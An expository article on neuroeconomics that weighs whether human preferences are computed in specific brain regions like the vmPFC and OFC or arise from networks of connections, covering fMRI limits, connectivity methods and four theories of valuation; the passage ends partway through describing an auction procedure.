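# Whether human preferences are located in particular brain regions or arise from connections between them

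## What it means to locate a preference in the brain

A person who regularly chooses coffee over tea when both are the same price prefers coffee. Neuroscientists disagree about what in the brain produces this preference. Some hold that a few regions, chiefly in the lower part of the frontal lobe, compute how much each drink is worth to the person, and that the preference lies in what those regions compute. Others hold that the preference arises from the way many regions connect and work together, so no single region contains it. According to *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, a review of brain-imaging research, where the brain represents an option's worth is a central question of neuroeconomics, the study of how brains choose between differently valued options.

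The dispute is part of an older one about the brain in general. In the nineteenth century, Paul Broca and Carl Wernicke traced losses of language to damage in particular parts of the brain. Genon, Reid and colleagues (2018), in *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, point out that Wernicke also proposed the first network account of language, which suggests that the two approaches need not conflict. Whether they do depends a good deal on what "located" and "distributed" mean.

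### Preference, subjective value and common currency

A preference is a disposition to rank or choose one option over another, so liking coffee is not by itself a preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats preferences as an agent's comparative evaluations and recounts a long argument over whether they are mental states. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining them by choices alone, without reference to the mind, though most economists have not gone that far. This disagreement affects what brain research can show about preferences. If a preference is only a pattern of choosing, then whatever mechanism produces the pattern is the mechanism of the preference. If it is a mental evaluation, choices are only evidence of it, and a researcher who has found the mechanism of choosing may still have missed the evaluation.

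On either reading, a preference persists even when it is not influencing a choice. The coffee drinker still prefers coffee while asleep. The preference therefore cannot consist only of the brain activity that occurs when the drinker orders, and something durable must shape that activity. The obvious candidate is the strength of synapses, the contacts through which one neuron affects another. This does not favour the view that preferences arise from connections between regions, since all the relevant synapses might lie inside one region.

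Subjective value is how much an option is worth to a person. Experimenters infer it from choices, monetary bids or ratings. It depends on more than taste. *Representations of Value in the Brain* (Stott and Redish, 2015) lists the size of a reward, its probability, the delay before it arrives and the effort needed to get it. Coffee that requires a long wait in a queue has less subjective value than the same coffee available immediately.

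A common currency is a single scale on which the brain is supposed to value unlike goods, so that it can compare a coffee with a bus ticket. The term covers two claims. The behavioural claim is that a person chooses as if every option had a number attached. The neural claim is that some group of neurons represents that number. The behavioural claim is true of anyone who can rank every pair in a finite set of options and whose rankings are transitive, which means that if they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Because that is all it requires, we can infer little from it about what the neurons do.

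People also don't always rank options transitively. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone comparing three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. The person prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball, and has no other reason to prefer either box in each pair. These preferences form a circle, so no assignment of single numbers to the boxes can reproduce them. According to the review *Subjective Values in Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, whether choosing always requires one integrated subjective value is still an open question.

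Six brain areas recur in this research.

| Region | Where it lies |
|---|---|
| Ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) | The lower middle part of the frontal lobe |
| Orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) | The part of the frontal lobe above the eyes, next to and partly overlapping the vmPFC |
| Ventral striatum | Deep beneath the cortex; it includes the nucleus accumbens |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (dlPFC) | The upper outer side of the frontal lobe |
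| Anterior cingulate cortex (ACC) | The front of a band of cortex on the inner face of each hemisphere |
| Insula | Cortex folded out of sight beneath the frontal, parietal and temporal lobes |

These regions have loosely defined borders, especially the vmPFC. Stott and Redish note that some authors use "vmPFC" and "OFC" as synonyms. According to *The Interplay of Hippocampus and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex in Memory-Based Decision Making*, the vmPFC is not a distinct anatomical area, and researchers have defined it in several ways, including by its connections to other areas. Two laboratories that report value signals "in the vmPFC" may therefore be referring to areas of cortex that only partly overlap.

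### Four things "localised" can mean

Take the claim that the coffee drinker's preference is located in the vmPFC. It could mean any of these:

1. Information: activity in the vmPFC varies with the subjective value of the drinks.
2. Specialisation: the vmPFC deals with value in particular, and its activity does not merely follow something that goes along with value.
3. Necessity: without the vmPFC the person would not have the preference.
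4. Control: changing the activity of the vmPFC changes which drink the person prefers.

The weakest claim, and the easiest to support, is that a region carries information about a preference. Researchers can test this by correlating the region's activity with value, or by decoding, which means predicting a value or choice from a pattern of activity. A positive result shows that the information is present in the region, but not that the brain uses it there. Stott and Redish cite value-related signals even in the primary visual cortex, and hardly anyone would conclude that a preference for coffee is located there.

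It is harder to show that a region specialises in value, because value usually varies with other things, such as salience, which is how much something stands out. A food that someone loves and a food that they detest both stand out, while a food that they are indifferent to does not. *Impact of appetitive and aversive outcomes on brain responses* describes an experiment by Litt and colleagues that separated value from salience. Participants in a scanner saw pictures of foods, from highly disliked to highly liked, and said whether they would eat each one afterwards. Signals in the middle part of the OFC followed value, rising from disliked to liked foods. The upper part of the ACC and the insula responded strongly to foods at both extremes, which indicates salience, and the ventral striatum showed a mixture of the two patterns. If the experiment had used only liked foods, all of these regions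 could have appeared to track value.

Evidence for necessity comes mainly from brain damage. Damage provides evidence about causes that correlation does not, but injuries do not occur at random, and Genon and colleagues warn that earlier illness or later reorganisation of the brain can distort the result. They also raise a deeper problem called degeneracy, which means that different neural systems can produce the same behaviour, so losing one of them need not abolish it. The vmPFC matters to preferences without being strictly necessary for them. Vaidya and Fellows (2020), in *Under construction*, report that damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe made people's choices less transitive in several studies, yet people with such damage can still form coherent, transitive preferences. Nor does being necessary for a choice make something the location of the preference. Someone who loses their sight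 can no longer choose between drinks by reading the labels, but their preference was not located in their eyes.

To show that a region controls a preference, a researcher must intervene, for example by stimulating the region. If a coffee drinker then starts choosing at random between coffee and tea, the stimulation has disturbed choosing in general. A steady switch to tea would be much better evidence that the region influences what the person prefers. Even then, the region might not be necessary for the preference, since the stimulation could work by affecting other regions downstream.

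### Three things "distributed" can mean

A preference might be distributed because several regions carry the same value signal. Stott and Redish consider this unlikely because studies keep finding small differences between the regions' signals. For instance, value signals in the ventral striatum appear earlier in a choice than those in the orbitofrontal cortex and ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

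A preference might instead be distributed because the regions have different roles. In Vaidya and Fellows's account, signals in the orbitofrontal cortex closely track an option's particular features, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex combines information into a more general value, and the lateral prefrontal cortex helps select the features that matter for the current goal. Those features will differ when someone is buying for their grandmother rather than for themselves.

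A preference might instead depend on the connection weights, which are the strengths of the links between units, so two brains with the same parts performing the same functions could still prefer different things.

Several of these claims are compatible with the four about localisation. Division of labour, for example, requires specialisation. Genon and colleagues argue more generally that specialised regions and interaction between regions are aspects of the same organisation, since what a region contributes to behaviour depends on what it receives and where it sends its output. Repetition does conflict with necessity, because if two regions hold the same signal and either can guide the choice, the preference survives the removal of one.

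A network also has a location, because its fibres begin and end in particular places and every synapse sits on a particular neuron. If all the synapses that bias a person towards coffee were on neurons in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the preference would depend on connection weights and also be located in the vmPFC, so both views would be right. Theories of how brains produce preferences differ mainly over how widely the decisive connections are spread and whether anyone can understand one region's role in isolation from the rest.

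In *The tip of the iceberg*, Noble, Curtiss and colleagues (2024) argue mostly against localisation for the human brain as a whole, because one area usually serves many functions, several systems can support one function, and what an area does varies with its context. But they too accept that some functions go with some areas with statistical regularity, and they expect older and more automatic functions to be easier to localise. If that is right, a preference for sweetness should be easier to localise than a preference for a particular wallpaper.

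### Two people with different weights

A small calculation illustrates the claim about connection weights. Ana and Ben each have two sensory units, one that responds to bitterness and one that responds to fragrance. In both people, coffee produces responses of 8 for bitterness and 2 for fragrance, and tea produces 3 and 6. Both units feed a value unit, which multiplies each input by the weight of its connection and adds the results. Ana's weights are 2 for bitterness and 1 for fragrance, while Ben's are 1 and 2.

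| Drink | Bitterness unit | Fragrance unit | Ana's value unit | Ben's value unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 8 | 2 | 2×8 + 1×2 = 18 | 1×8 + 2×2 = 12 |
| Tea | 3 | 6 | 2×3 + 1×6 = 12 | 1×3 + 2×6 = 15 |

Ana prefers coffee and Ben prefers tea. If a person gives weight *a* to bitterness and weight *b* to fragrance, the value of coffee minus the value of tea is 5*a* − 4*b*, so they prefer coffee whenever *a* is more than 0.8 times *b*. Lowering Ana's bitterness weight from 2 to below 0.8 would make her prefer tea, although her sensory unit would respond to coffee's bitterness as before.

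A researcher who recorded the sensory units would find no difference between Ana and Ben. Another who recorded the value unit would find that in each person it responds more to the drink that person prefers, and would report a value signal there. That report would be correct, and destroying the unit would abolish both preferences, but only the weights explain why Ana's value unit favours coffee and Ben's favours tea. A possible real counterpart is musical anhedonia, in which people hear music normally and enjoy other things but get no pleasure from music.

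The example gives each brain a single value unit, but some researchers doubt that real brains have one, and choosing well does not require it. In *Using a Simple Neural Network to Delineate Some Principles*, Balasubramani, Moreno-Bote and Hayden (2018) trained 300 small artificial networks to choose between two gambles. Each network had four input units, for the size and probability of the two rewards, then three layers of 20 units and two output units. Training altered only the connection weights. The trained networks chose the better gamble about 85 per cent of the time. More than 80 per cent of the units carried information about rewards, probabilities, positions and choices, and no network fully combined reward and probability into one value before the output. The researchers do not present the networks as a model of the brain, but the results show that value signals can be spread throughout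 a system that has no value region.

### What fMRI measures

Much of the human evidence comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures neural activity indirectly. Active neurons use oxygen, and the blood vessels respond by delivering more fresh blood than the neurons need. Oxygen-rich blood has different magnetic properties from oxygen-poor blood, and the scanner measures the change as the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal. According to *Making Sense of Real-Time Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging (rtfMRI) and rtfMRI Neurofeedback*, the signal peaks 5 to 6 seconds after the activity and usually changes by only 0.5 to 1.5 per cent.

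The scanner takes this measurement in each voxel, a box of brain tissue at most a few millimetres on each side. *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data* explains that the signal mainly reflects the input to the neurons there rather than their output. A value signal in the vmPFC may therefore partly reflect input from other regions.

Inferring neural activity from the BOLD signal is less reliable than researchers long assumed. In *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025) scanned 40 people during mental arithmetic, recall of their own past and two baseline conditions, and measured oxygen use alongside the BOLD signal. In about 40 per cent of the voxels with a significant BOLD change, oxygen use moved in the opposite direction. The mismatch was especially common in the default mode network, a set of areas that includes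 part of the vmPFC. Increases in the signal did go with greater oxygen use on average, but decreases were hard to interpret. None of the tasks involved choosing between goods, so it is unknown how much the problem affects value signals. Air-filled sinuses near the OFC also distort the magnetic field and can wipe out the signal, as *The orbitofrontal cortex* notes, so a scan that finds no activity there is weak evidence that none occurred.

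### From regions to connections

In the standard method, researchers analyse such data one voxel at a time. For each voxel they fit the equation signal = constant + β × subjective value + noise, with the value term adjusted for the delay in the blood response. Where β is reliably above zero, they report a value signal. Because they test thousands of voxels, they have to set a strict threshold that only the strongest effects pass, so an area left blank on the map may still carry a value signal. The iceberg in Noble and colleagues' title refers to this effect of the threshold.

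The alternative is to analyse pairs of regions. *A Study of the Brain Network Connectivity in Visual-Word Pairing Associative Learning* is a typical case from memory research: its authors divided the brain into 246 regions, averaged the signal in each and correlated every region with every other. This gives a table of 246 by 246 entries, or 30,135 distinct pairs. The quantity in each entry is functional connectivity, the statistical dependence between the activity of two regions over time, and usually it is the ordinary correlation coefficient:

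r = cov(x, y) / (sd(x) × sd(y))

Here x and y are the two signals, cov is their covariance, and sd is the standard deviation of each. The result ranges from −1 to 1.

A correlation between activity in two regions is called "connectivity", but it does not establish that one region influences the other. The regions may correlate because one influences the other, in either direction or both. Stephan, Fink and Marshall (2007) point out in *Mechanisms of hemispheric specialization* that a third influence on both regions can also produce a correlation. For example, if two unconnected regions receive the same fluctuating input, say from a system that governs alertness, and each adds independent noise with the same variance as that input, their correlation will be 0.5.

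Researchers who have recorded the shared source can subtract its contribution, which greatly weakened the false link in a simulation in *A Tutorial Review of Functional Connectivity Analysis Methods and Their Interpretational Pitfalls*, but usually nobody has recorded it. In *The lure of misleading causal statements in functional connectivity research*, Mehler and Kording (2018) argue that the unobserved influences on any two brain signals vastly outnumber the observed ones, and that correlations between the signals therefore reveal little about mechanism.

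Even the sign of a correlation between two units can differ from the sign of the connection between them. When Ben moves from tea to coffee, his bitterness unit rises from 3 to 8 and his value unit falls from 15 to 12. Their correlation across the two drinks is −1, although the connection between them has a positive weight. This happens because the fragrance unit moves the other way and has a larger effect on the value unit.

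Effective connectivity is meant to get closer to the weights. It is the influence of one region on another, as estimated by a causal model of the recorded activity. In the best-known method, dynamic causal modelling, the researcher writes down which regions might drive which, adds a model of the blood response, and finds the strengths of influence that best reproduce the data. For one task condition *u* the core equation is

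dx/dt = (A + uB)x + Cu

where x is the activity of the regions, A holds their standing influences on one another, B holds the changes that the condition makes to those influences, and C holds the direct effect of the condition on each region. Researchers have used effective connectivity to relate the influence of the dlPFC on the vmPFC to people's willingness to wait for a larger reward, in *Activity in dlPFC and its effective connectivity to vmPFC*.

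Mehler and Kording extend their objection to these models. Friston, Moran and Seth (2013), in *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling*, note that a dynamic causal model can include an unrecorded source, and cite an anaesthesia study in which adding a hidden source in the thalamus improved the model. This addresses the objection only for the hidden sources a modeller thinks to include.

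Structural connectivity, finally, means the physical nerve-fibre pathways between regions. In living people, researchers usually trace them with diffusion imaging, a form of MRI that follows water moving along fibres. *Cerebellar Contributions to Cerebral Connectivity in Severe Mental Illness* notes that the standard version cannot separate fibres that cross within a voxel, and that the tracing misses some long pathways and shows others that do not exist. The main limitation, which Stephan and colleagues stress, is that even perfect knowledge of the anatomy would not show how strongly each connection acts, and systems with identical wiring can behave in entirely different ways. A flawless map of the wiring Ana and Ben share would therefore not show which of them prefers tea.

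## Theories of how the brain produces a preference

Four competing theories describe what happens in the brain when a person sees a coffee and a tea and chooses the coffee. They differ on whether the brain gives each drink a value and, if it does, whether that value causes the choice or only accompanies it.

### One value for each good

The idea that people compare options on a single internal scale is much older than brain scanning. Hayden and Niv (2021) reject the idea in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* and trace it to a puzzle that Daniel Bernoulli addressed in 1738. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins 1 dollar if that happens on the first toss, 2 dollars on the second, 4 on the third and so on. Each possible toss adds half a dollar to the expected winnings (½ × 1, ¼ × 2, ⅛ × 4), so the total is infinite, yet people will not pay even 10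 dollars to play. Bernoulli proposed that choices depend on the subjective value of money, which rises more slowly than the amount. If it rises as the logarithm of the amount won, the game is worth only as much as a guaranteed 2 dollars.

In *The root of all value*, Levy and Glimcher (2012) turned this description of choices into a claim about the brain. They argued that a few areas encode value on a common scale. Based on a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many earlier studies, they named part of the vmPFC as the main area.

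The most detailed version is the good-based model of the neuroscientist Camillo Padoa-Schioppa. It has four steps:

1. The brain registers which goods are on offer and what bears on their value, such as kind, amount, probability and cost.
2. Neurons in the OFC combine these into one value for each good.
3. A circuit compares the values, and one good wins. Padoa-Schioppa and Conen (2017), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex*, place this circuit within the OFC too.
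4. Other areas turn the chosen good into a movement, such as reaching for the cup.

In an earlier, action-based model, the brain assigns value to grasping the coffee or grasping the tea rather than to the drinks. Petracca (2022), in *The utility of goods or actions?*, describes how the evidence shifted from this model towards a goods-based one. Paul Glimcher and a colleague found neurons in a monkey's parietal cortex whose activity varied with the size and probability of the reward for looking in a particular direction. Later recordings favoured the goods-based model because some OFC neurons responded to the value of a juice regardless of where it appeared on the screen or which movement obtained it.

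In the good-based model, the value of a good does not depend on what else is available, which would explain why people's choices are mostly transitive. *Utility-free heuristic models of two-option choice* (Padoa-Schioppa, 2015) briefly states the main argument for the model, which combines the findings that neurons in the OFC and vmPFC encode the value of goods and that damage to these areas disrupts choices. Each finding is weak evidence alone, but together they are harder to dismiss. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, which supports the model, notes that researchers are still working out how the OFC shares the task with neighbouring areas.

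Rewards with two components allow a stricter test, and *Studying neural responses for multi-component economic choices in human and non-human primates* describes how to run such experiments. A monkey may have no preference between a mixture with a lot of juice A and a little of juice B and one with a little of A and a lot of B. A neuron that encodes value on a single scale should respond equally to both mixtures, even though their contents differ.

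Petracca considers the cost of actions the most controversial part of the model. A coffee on the fourth floor is the same good as one on the ground floor, but it takes more climbing to get. Cai and Padoa-Schioppa (2019), in *Neuronal evidence for good-based economic decisions under variable action costs*, asked whether the brain combines such costs with value while planning a movement or includes them in the good's value beforehand. They varied how far monkeys had to move their eyes, and found that the monkeys still decided between goods rather than between movements. But Petracca points out that this result depends on a task that separates choosing from acting, which is rarely possible outside a laboratory. Petracca adds that other studies have found that the ACC, not the OFC, combines value with the cost of action.

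### Values that may share no scale

Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, make the more basic objection that there is no common scale for the brain to represent. They imagine a university choosing between two applicants using teaching ratings and the h-index, a measure based on citations of a researcher's work. Applicant A has an h-index of 62 and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10, while Applicant B has an h-index of 40 and a teaching rating of 7. Walasek and Brown deny that there is any fact about whether A's 22-point lead in research is bigger than B's 3-point lead in teaching. They call research and teaching "covering values", meaning standards for comparing options in a particular context. Two covering values are incommensurable if there is no higher standard for comparing them.

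This would explain why people value health and safety inconsistently, and why what they pay for relief from pain depends heavily on how much money they have available. It would also explain why adding a third option can reverse someone's preference between two others. Walasek and Brown suggest that the extra option changes which covering value the person has in mind, and they expect such reversals to disappear if the experimenter says which value matters.

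But a person with a common scale could behave in the same ways. A department that switched from A to B when it ran short of teachers might be using a single scale and giving teaching more weight, much as Ana would switch to tea if she gave bitterness less weight. Walasek and Brown acknowledge that they cannot easily prove that no common scale exists. Their argument shows that inconsistent choices can arise without one, but not that the brain lacks one.

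If they are right, people facing several covering values must either pick one or count how many each option wins on, and counting can produce circular preferences. Suppose someone ranks flats P, Q and R from best to worst in the order PQR on rent, QRP on space and RPQ on location. P beats Q on rent and location, Q beats R on rent and space, and R beats P on space and location, which makes a circle like the one among the boxes of ornaments. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem generalises this problem by showing that no rule for combining separate rankings of three or more options into one can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Walasek and Brown conclude that some inconsistency is unavoidable for anyone whose values are incommensurable.

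### Many areas choosing at once

In the good-based model, the brain values the options, then compares them, then initiates a movement. Hunt and Hayden (2017) reject this sequence in *A distributed, hierarchical and recurrent framework for reward-based choice*. They argue that many regions repeatedly carry out similar computations, and that the choice emerges from all of them. The regions form a hierarchy in which some process information over shorter periods than others, and feedback lets later processing influence earlier processing.

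Within a region, options compete through mutual inhibition, in which the groups of neurons supporting each option suppress one another. Suppose one group supports coffee and another supports tea, and each group's activity equals its input minus half the other group's activity. If the inputs are 10 for coffee and 8 for tea, the activities settle at 8 and 4, which doubles coffee's lead. If tea's input drops to 6, the coffee group's activity rises to about 9.3, even though coffee's input is still 10.

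A researcher recording from the coffee group would see its activity rise as coffee became better relative to tea, and might call this a value signal. But the group's inputs could reflect fragrance alone rather than value, while similar competitions over price or warmth take place in other areas. This is one way to understand Hunt and Hayden's claim that some correlates of value are emergent and not explicitly represented.

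Honeybees choose a nest site in a comparable way. According to Hayden and Niv, sites differ on roughly 20 dimensions, but each scout checks only three or four and judges even those poorly. Scouts that find a good site recruit others to it, and this positive feedback largely determines the choice. The scouts' signals correlate weakly with the site's quality, although no bee has calculated it.

Paul Cisek's distributed consensus model extends the idea to movement. In Petracca's description, the brain simultaneously represents how desirable the goods are and how to move to get them, and each representation biases the other until they agree. When no immediate movement matters, as in buying a house, the model reduces to a choice between goods. Petracca thinks Cisek's model suits everyday life better than the good-based model, since people often start to act before they have finished choosing.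 Petracca also warns that some evidence for separate stages may come from experimental design. Researchers build tasks that separate choosing from moving, then treat different activity in the two phases as evidence that the brain separates them.

The main weakness of distributed accounts is that they are compatible with so many results, including value signals in almost any brain area. Brain damage is a better test because, if many areas can contribute to a choice, losing one should usually do limited harm. An injury to a small area that abolished orderly choice but left perception, memory and movement intact would count heavily against Hunt and Hayden's account.

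### A network that makes value

Most models of choice take values as given and explain how people use them to choose. Pessiglione and Daunizeau (2021), in *Bridging across functional models*, try to explain where the values come from. They argue that some part of the brain has to construct subjective value, because such value is not a feature of the outside world that the brain could detect, as it detects colour or speed. They propose that value is constructed in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC), defined broadly to include the part near the midline.

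Their artificial network has two layers. Units in the input layer respond to features of an item, such as the sugar in a drink, and units in the integration layer combine those features. A neuron elsewhere can then read out the item's value as a weighted sum of the integration units' activity. Many units together therefore represent the value that a single unit represents for Ana or Ben.

Some of the weights can be negative, which helps explain why human scans usually show activity increasing with value, even though in monkeys, neurons whose activity falls as value rises are about as common as neurons whose activity increases. For example, two integration units might have weights of +1 and −1. If a better drink raises the first unit's activity by 6 and lowers the second's by 4, the value rises by 10 but total activity rises by only 2. A scanner measures something like total activity, so it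 would detect a small positive signal.

Pessiglione and Daunizeau simulated networks of 128 randomly connected units, varying the proportions of integration units and of positive weights. They selected the settings at which the correlation between total activity and value was between 0.05 and 0.1, as in their human data. In those networks, activity rose with value in an average of 52.2 per cent of units, compared with 53.8 per cent of neurons in an earlier set of monkey recordings. This similarity is only modest support, because many networks with balanced positive and negative weights would give a figure near half.

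*Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values* (Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum, 2021) argues that the OFC represents the structure of a task, such as an animal's position in a sequence of trials, and that value is only one of the things the brain derives from that structure. In Pessiglione and Daunizeau's network, position in a task is another input, so researchers should be able to decode it alongside value. The network can therefore explain recordings of both, but Zhou and colleagues also have evidence from interventions. Well-trained rats kept choosing normally between food pellets while researchers inactivated their OFC, which is surprising if the OFC makes the values that guide such choices. However, *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* (Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues, 2020) found that inactivating part of the orbital cortex in mice badly disrupted choices between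 juices.

For choices between two items, Pessiglione and Daunizeau add feedback connections so that the integration layer holds the values of both the current item and the previous one. Different sets of weights read out the two values. When they removed integration units at random, the networks began to produce circular preferences, because the damage changed an option's value by different amounts depending on whether it came first or second. Once more than 70 per cent of the units were gone, circular preferences were more common than the 25 per cent expected from random values. With every unit gone, there were no circular preferences because the network no longer distinguished between the options.

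This leads to the unusual prediction that people with OFC damage should be especially likely to contradict themselves when they see the same two options in the opposite order. Pessiglione and Daunizeau leave open how the network learns its weights and where the brain compares the values the network produces.

### No value by default

Hayden and Niv think that the brain usually does not compute values on a common scale. By "value" they mean a single number for what a good is worth, one that belongs to the good itself and is comparable with the number for any other good. Their argument rests on four premises:

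1. Researchers can infer value only from behaviour, chiefly choices, and choices also reflect other things, such as a tendency to press the same button again or to favour what one has looked at longest. A theorist could count these influences as part of value, but then every possible choice would maximise value and the concept would explain nothing.
2. Different ways of eliciting value give different answers. If people consulted one internal scale, the answers should match.
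3. Brain signals that correlate with value also correlate with attention, with the vigour of a movement, with plans for action and with the identity of the good. A correlation with value therefore does not show that a signal encodes value.
4. People can make choices, and learn to make better ones, without computing values.

They conclude that researchers should show that a task involves valuation before looking for the mechanism behind it. None of the premises rules out a value signal, and the argument is strongest as a challenge to routinely assuming that one exists.

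The premise about elicitation draws on work by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic. In their best-known experiments, many people chose a bet with a high chance of a modest win over a long shot at a large prize, yet put a higher price on the long shot. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that people construct preferences when they need them rather than looking them up on a stored scale. If so, what persists in a coffee drinker's brain from one morning to the next could be a method of choosing rather than a stored value.

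One way to choose between options is to use a heuristic, or simple rule of thumb. Someone using the "priority heuristic" compares options on one dimension and moves to the next only if the first doesn't settle the choice. For example, a person looking for a flat might compare rents, and consider location only if the rents are close. Hayden and Niv cite heuristics that reproduce several well-known irregularities in human choice, including some intransitive choices. They add that heuristics fit people's responses to Bernoulli's coin game better than subjective value does, because a value curve steep enough to explain those responses fails to explain other choices.

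People may also learn directly what to do. In reinforcement learning, the study of how people, animals and machines learn from reward, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action. An actor-critic system learns a policy with two components. The critic estimates how much reward to expect in a situation, and the actor stores a tendency to take each action. After each outcome, the system calculates a prediction error:

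δ = reward received − reward expected

This simple form leaves out later rewards. A positive δ strengthens the tendency to repeat the action, and a negative δ weakens it. Hayden and Niv give the example of four actions that yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor's tendencies may end up as 0, 0, 1 and 0. The system then always takes one of the best actions, but its tendencies don't show that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

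Hayden and Niv cite an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues as evidence that people learn in this way. Participants learned which of two options was more likely to bring a reward and, separately, which of two others was less likely to bring a punishment. When they then had to choose between the less rewarding option and the less punishing one, they tended to choose the less punishing one, although it was worth less.

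To see why a policy learner would do this, suppose that the rewarding options yield 0.75 and 0.25 on average, the punishing options yield −0.25 and −0.75, and the critic expects the average of each pair, which is 0.5 or −0.5. The option worth 0.25 does worse than expected, so the tendency to choose it weakens. The option worth −0.25 does better than expected, so the tendency to choose it strengthens. Theories in which the brain rescales value to fit its context could also explain the result. Hayden and Niv concede that such theories could explain other effects of context on choice.

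Those who think the brain represents values have stronger replies. Pessiglione and Daunizeau argue that relative preferences cannot explain how people rate their liking for a single painting they have never seen before. Activity in the OFC also varies with how high such ratings are. *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* reports that weak electrical stimulation of a monkey's OFC raised the value of individual offers and shifted its choices accordingly. Hayden and Niv could say that the stimulation strengthened a tendency to choose rather than changing a value. But a tendency that varies in degree, belongs to a particular good and can increase for one offer at a time is quite close to a value.

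Hayden and Niv also accept that the brain can calculate values when it needs to. Much of the dispute is therefore about how often it does this, and they propose a way to find out. If neurons encode value, they should respond to a new combination of two symbols, each promising 0.1 ml of juice, much as they respond to one symbol promising 0.2 ml. The response should also stay the same if researchers make a monkey favour a symbol just by showing it often. When they wrote, they knew of no experiment that had tested whether responses to new combinations add up in this way.

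### Whether preferences are brain states at all

Even if researchers found neurons whose activity followed value perfectly, they would need a case in which value and preference differ to show that the neurons encode value and not preference. But preference is their only measure of value. Hayden and Niv call this "the neuroeconomic relativity problem". How serious it is depends on what a preference is, and many economists doubt that preferences exist in the brain. Schultz (2008), in *Introduction. Neuroeconomics*, recalls an economics professor who dismissed the field as silly, and a psychiatrist who replied that many neuroscientists assume that the brain controls behaviour.

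On the "as if" reading, a theory of preference only has to predict choices. The economist Milton Friedman compared people to a skilled billiards player, who makes shots as if he had worked out the geometry, whether or not he knows any. A theory that people compare values therefore succeeds if they choose as if they did, and a brain scan that found no value signal would not refute it.

The revealed-preference view follows Samuelson in defining preferences by choices alone. Bernheim (2008), in *Neuroeconomics*, describes preferences and utility functions as constructs that economists invent to summarise regular behaviour. Bernheim's framework shows why this makes brain data less important. Let *x* be conditions that economists observe, such as prices and income, and ω everything else that affects a choice *y*. Neural activity is *z* = Z(*x*, ω), and the choice is *y* = Y(*z*, *x*, ω). Substituting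 one into the other gives

*y* = Y(Z(*x*, ω), *x*, ω) = f(*x*, ω)

Economists want to know how people's choices depend on their circumstances, and very different brain processes can produce the same relationship between the two. On this view, two people whose choices depend on circumstances in the same way have the same preferences, even if one person's brain computes values and the other's follows heuristics. Bernheim still sees possible uses for brain data, such as supplying new variables or helping economists choose between models.

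The mentalist view holds that a preference is a mental state that helps to cause choices. Much of neuroeconomics fits this view, since its researchers look for values that the brain actually computes. This is the only view on which a brain scan could, in principle, show that someone's choices misrepresent what they prefer.

Imagine a woman who always orders coffee, but whose vmPFC responds more strongly to tea. Under the "as if" reading, the scan is irrelevant as long as the theory predicts her orders. Under the revealed-preference view, she prefers coffee, and the scan is at most evidence of how her brain produces that pattern. A mentalist could suggest that she prefers tea and orders coffee out of habit, but would need independent reasons to trust the signal over her behaviour. Her testimony might help, as might a change in her orders once the habit was broken.

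If a preference is a disposition to rank or choose, it presumably has some physical basis in the brain, which scans can help to find. But a scan alone would not establish that a coffee drinker prefers tea, because what she would choose or say in other circumstances also matters.

Petracca criticises supporters of the good-based model for also trying to define economic choice by its neural signature. They count a choice as economic only if the brain represents the goods independently of actions. By that definition, choosing between two wines on a menu might be an economic choice while choosing between the same two bottles in hand might not, although in daily life nobody would see these as different kinds of choice.

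### What each account predicts

The accounts' authors have written more about value signals than about connectivity, so the last column mostly contains inferences from how each account works.

| Account | Brain imaging | Recordings from neurons | Damage | Connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common currency | The same part of the vmPFC or OFC tracks the value of unlike goods | OFC neurons encode a good's value whatever the alternatives or the movement required | Damage to the OFC or vmPFC disrupts choices between many kinds of goods | Information about features converges on the value area, and the chosen good influences movement areas |
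| Distributed choice | Many areas show signals related to value | Options compete in several areas during the same period | Losing one area usually does limited harm | Areas influence one another in both directions while the choice forms |
| Value-making network | Overall activity rises weakly with value, and patterns of activity reveal features | Activity rises with value in some OFC neurons and falls in others; different weights read out current and previous values | Partial damage produces circular preferences and makes choices depend on the order of options | Connection weights from features to integrating neurons determine preferences |
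| No value by default | Signals follow attention, identity or relative preference, and change when preference changes without a change in worth | Responses depend on the alternatives and do not add up as values should | Choices that rest on habits or heuristics can survive OFC damage | Learning changes links between situations and actions, without a necessary stop at a value area |

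## Brain imaging of regions that track value

If the brain represents the value of different kinds of goods on one scale, the same part of the vmPFC or OFC should respond more strongly the more a person values an item, whether it is a snack, a sum of money or a piece of music. To test this, an experimenter needs to measure how much the person values each item and how strongly each part of the brain responds to it.

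### The auction

Simply asking people what they would pay gives unreliable answers. According to Newton-Fenner, Hewitt and colleagues (2023), in *Economic value in the Brain*, people who face no real purchase have little reason to report their values accurately, and they tend to name higher prices than real buyers do. Many laboratories therefore use the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak auction, in which a single bidder plays against a random price. *The Fox and the Grapes*, an experiment with snack foods, ran it like this:

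1. Participants saw 44 snacks one at a time and stated the most they would pay for each, from 0 to 4 euros.
2. At the end, they drew a card to select one snack and rolled dice to set its price, from 0 to 3.99 euros.
3. If their bid for that snack was at least as high as the price, they bought it. They paid the price on the dice, not their bid.
4. If their bid was lower, they bought nothing.

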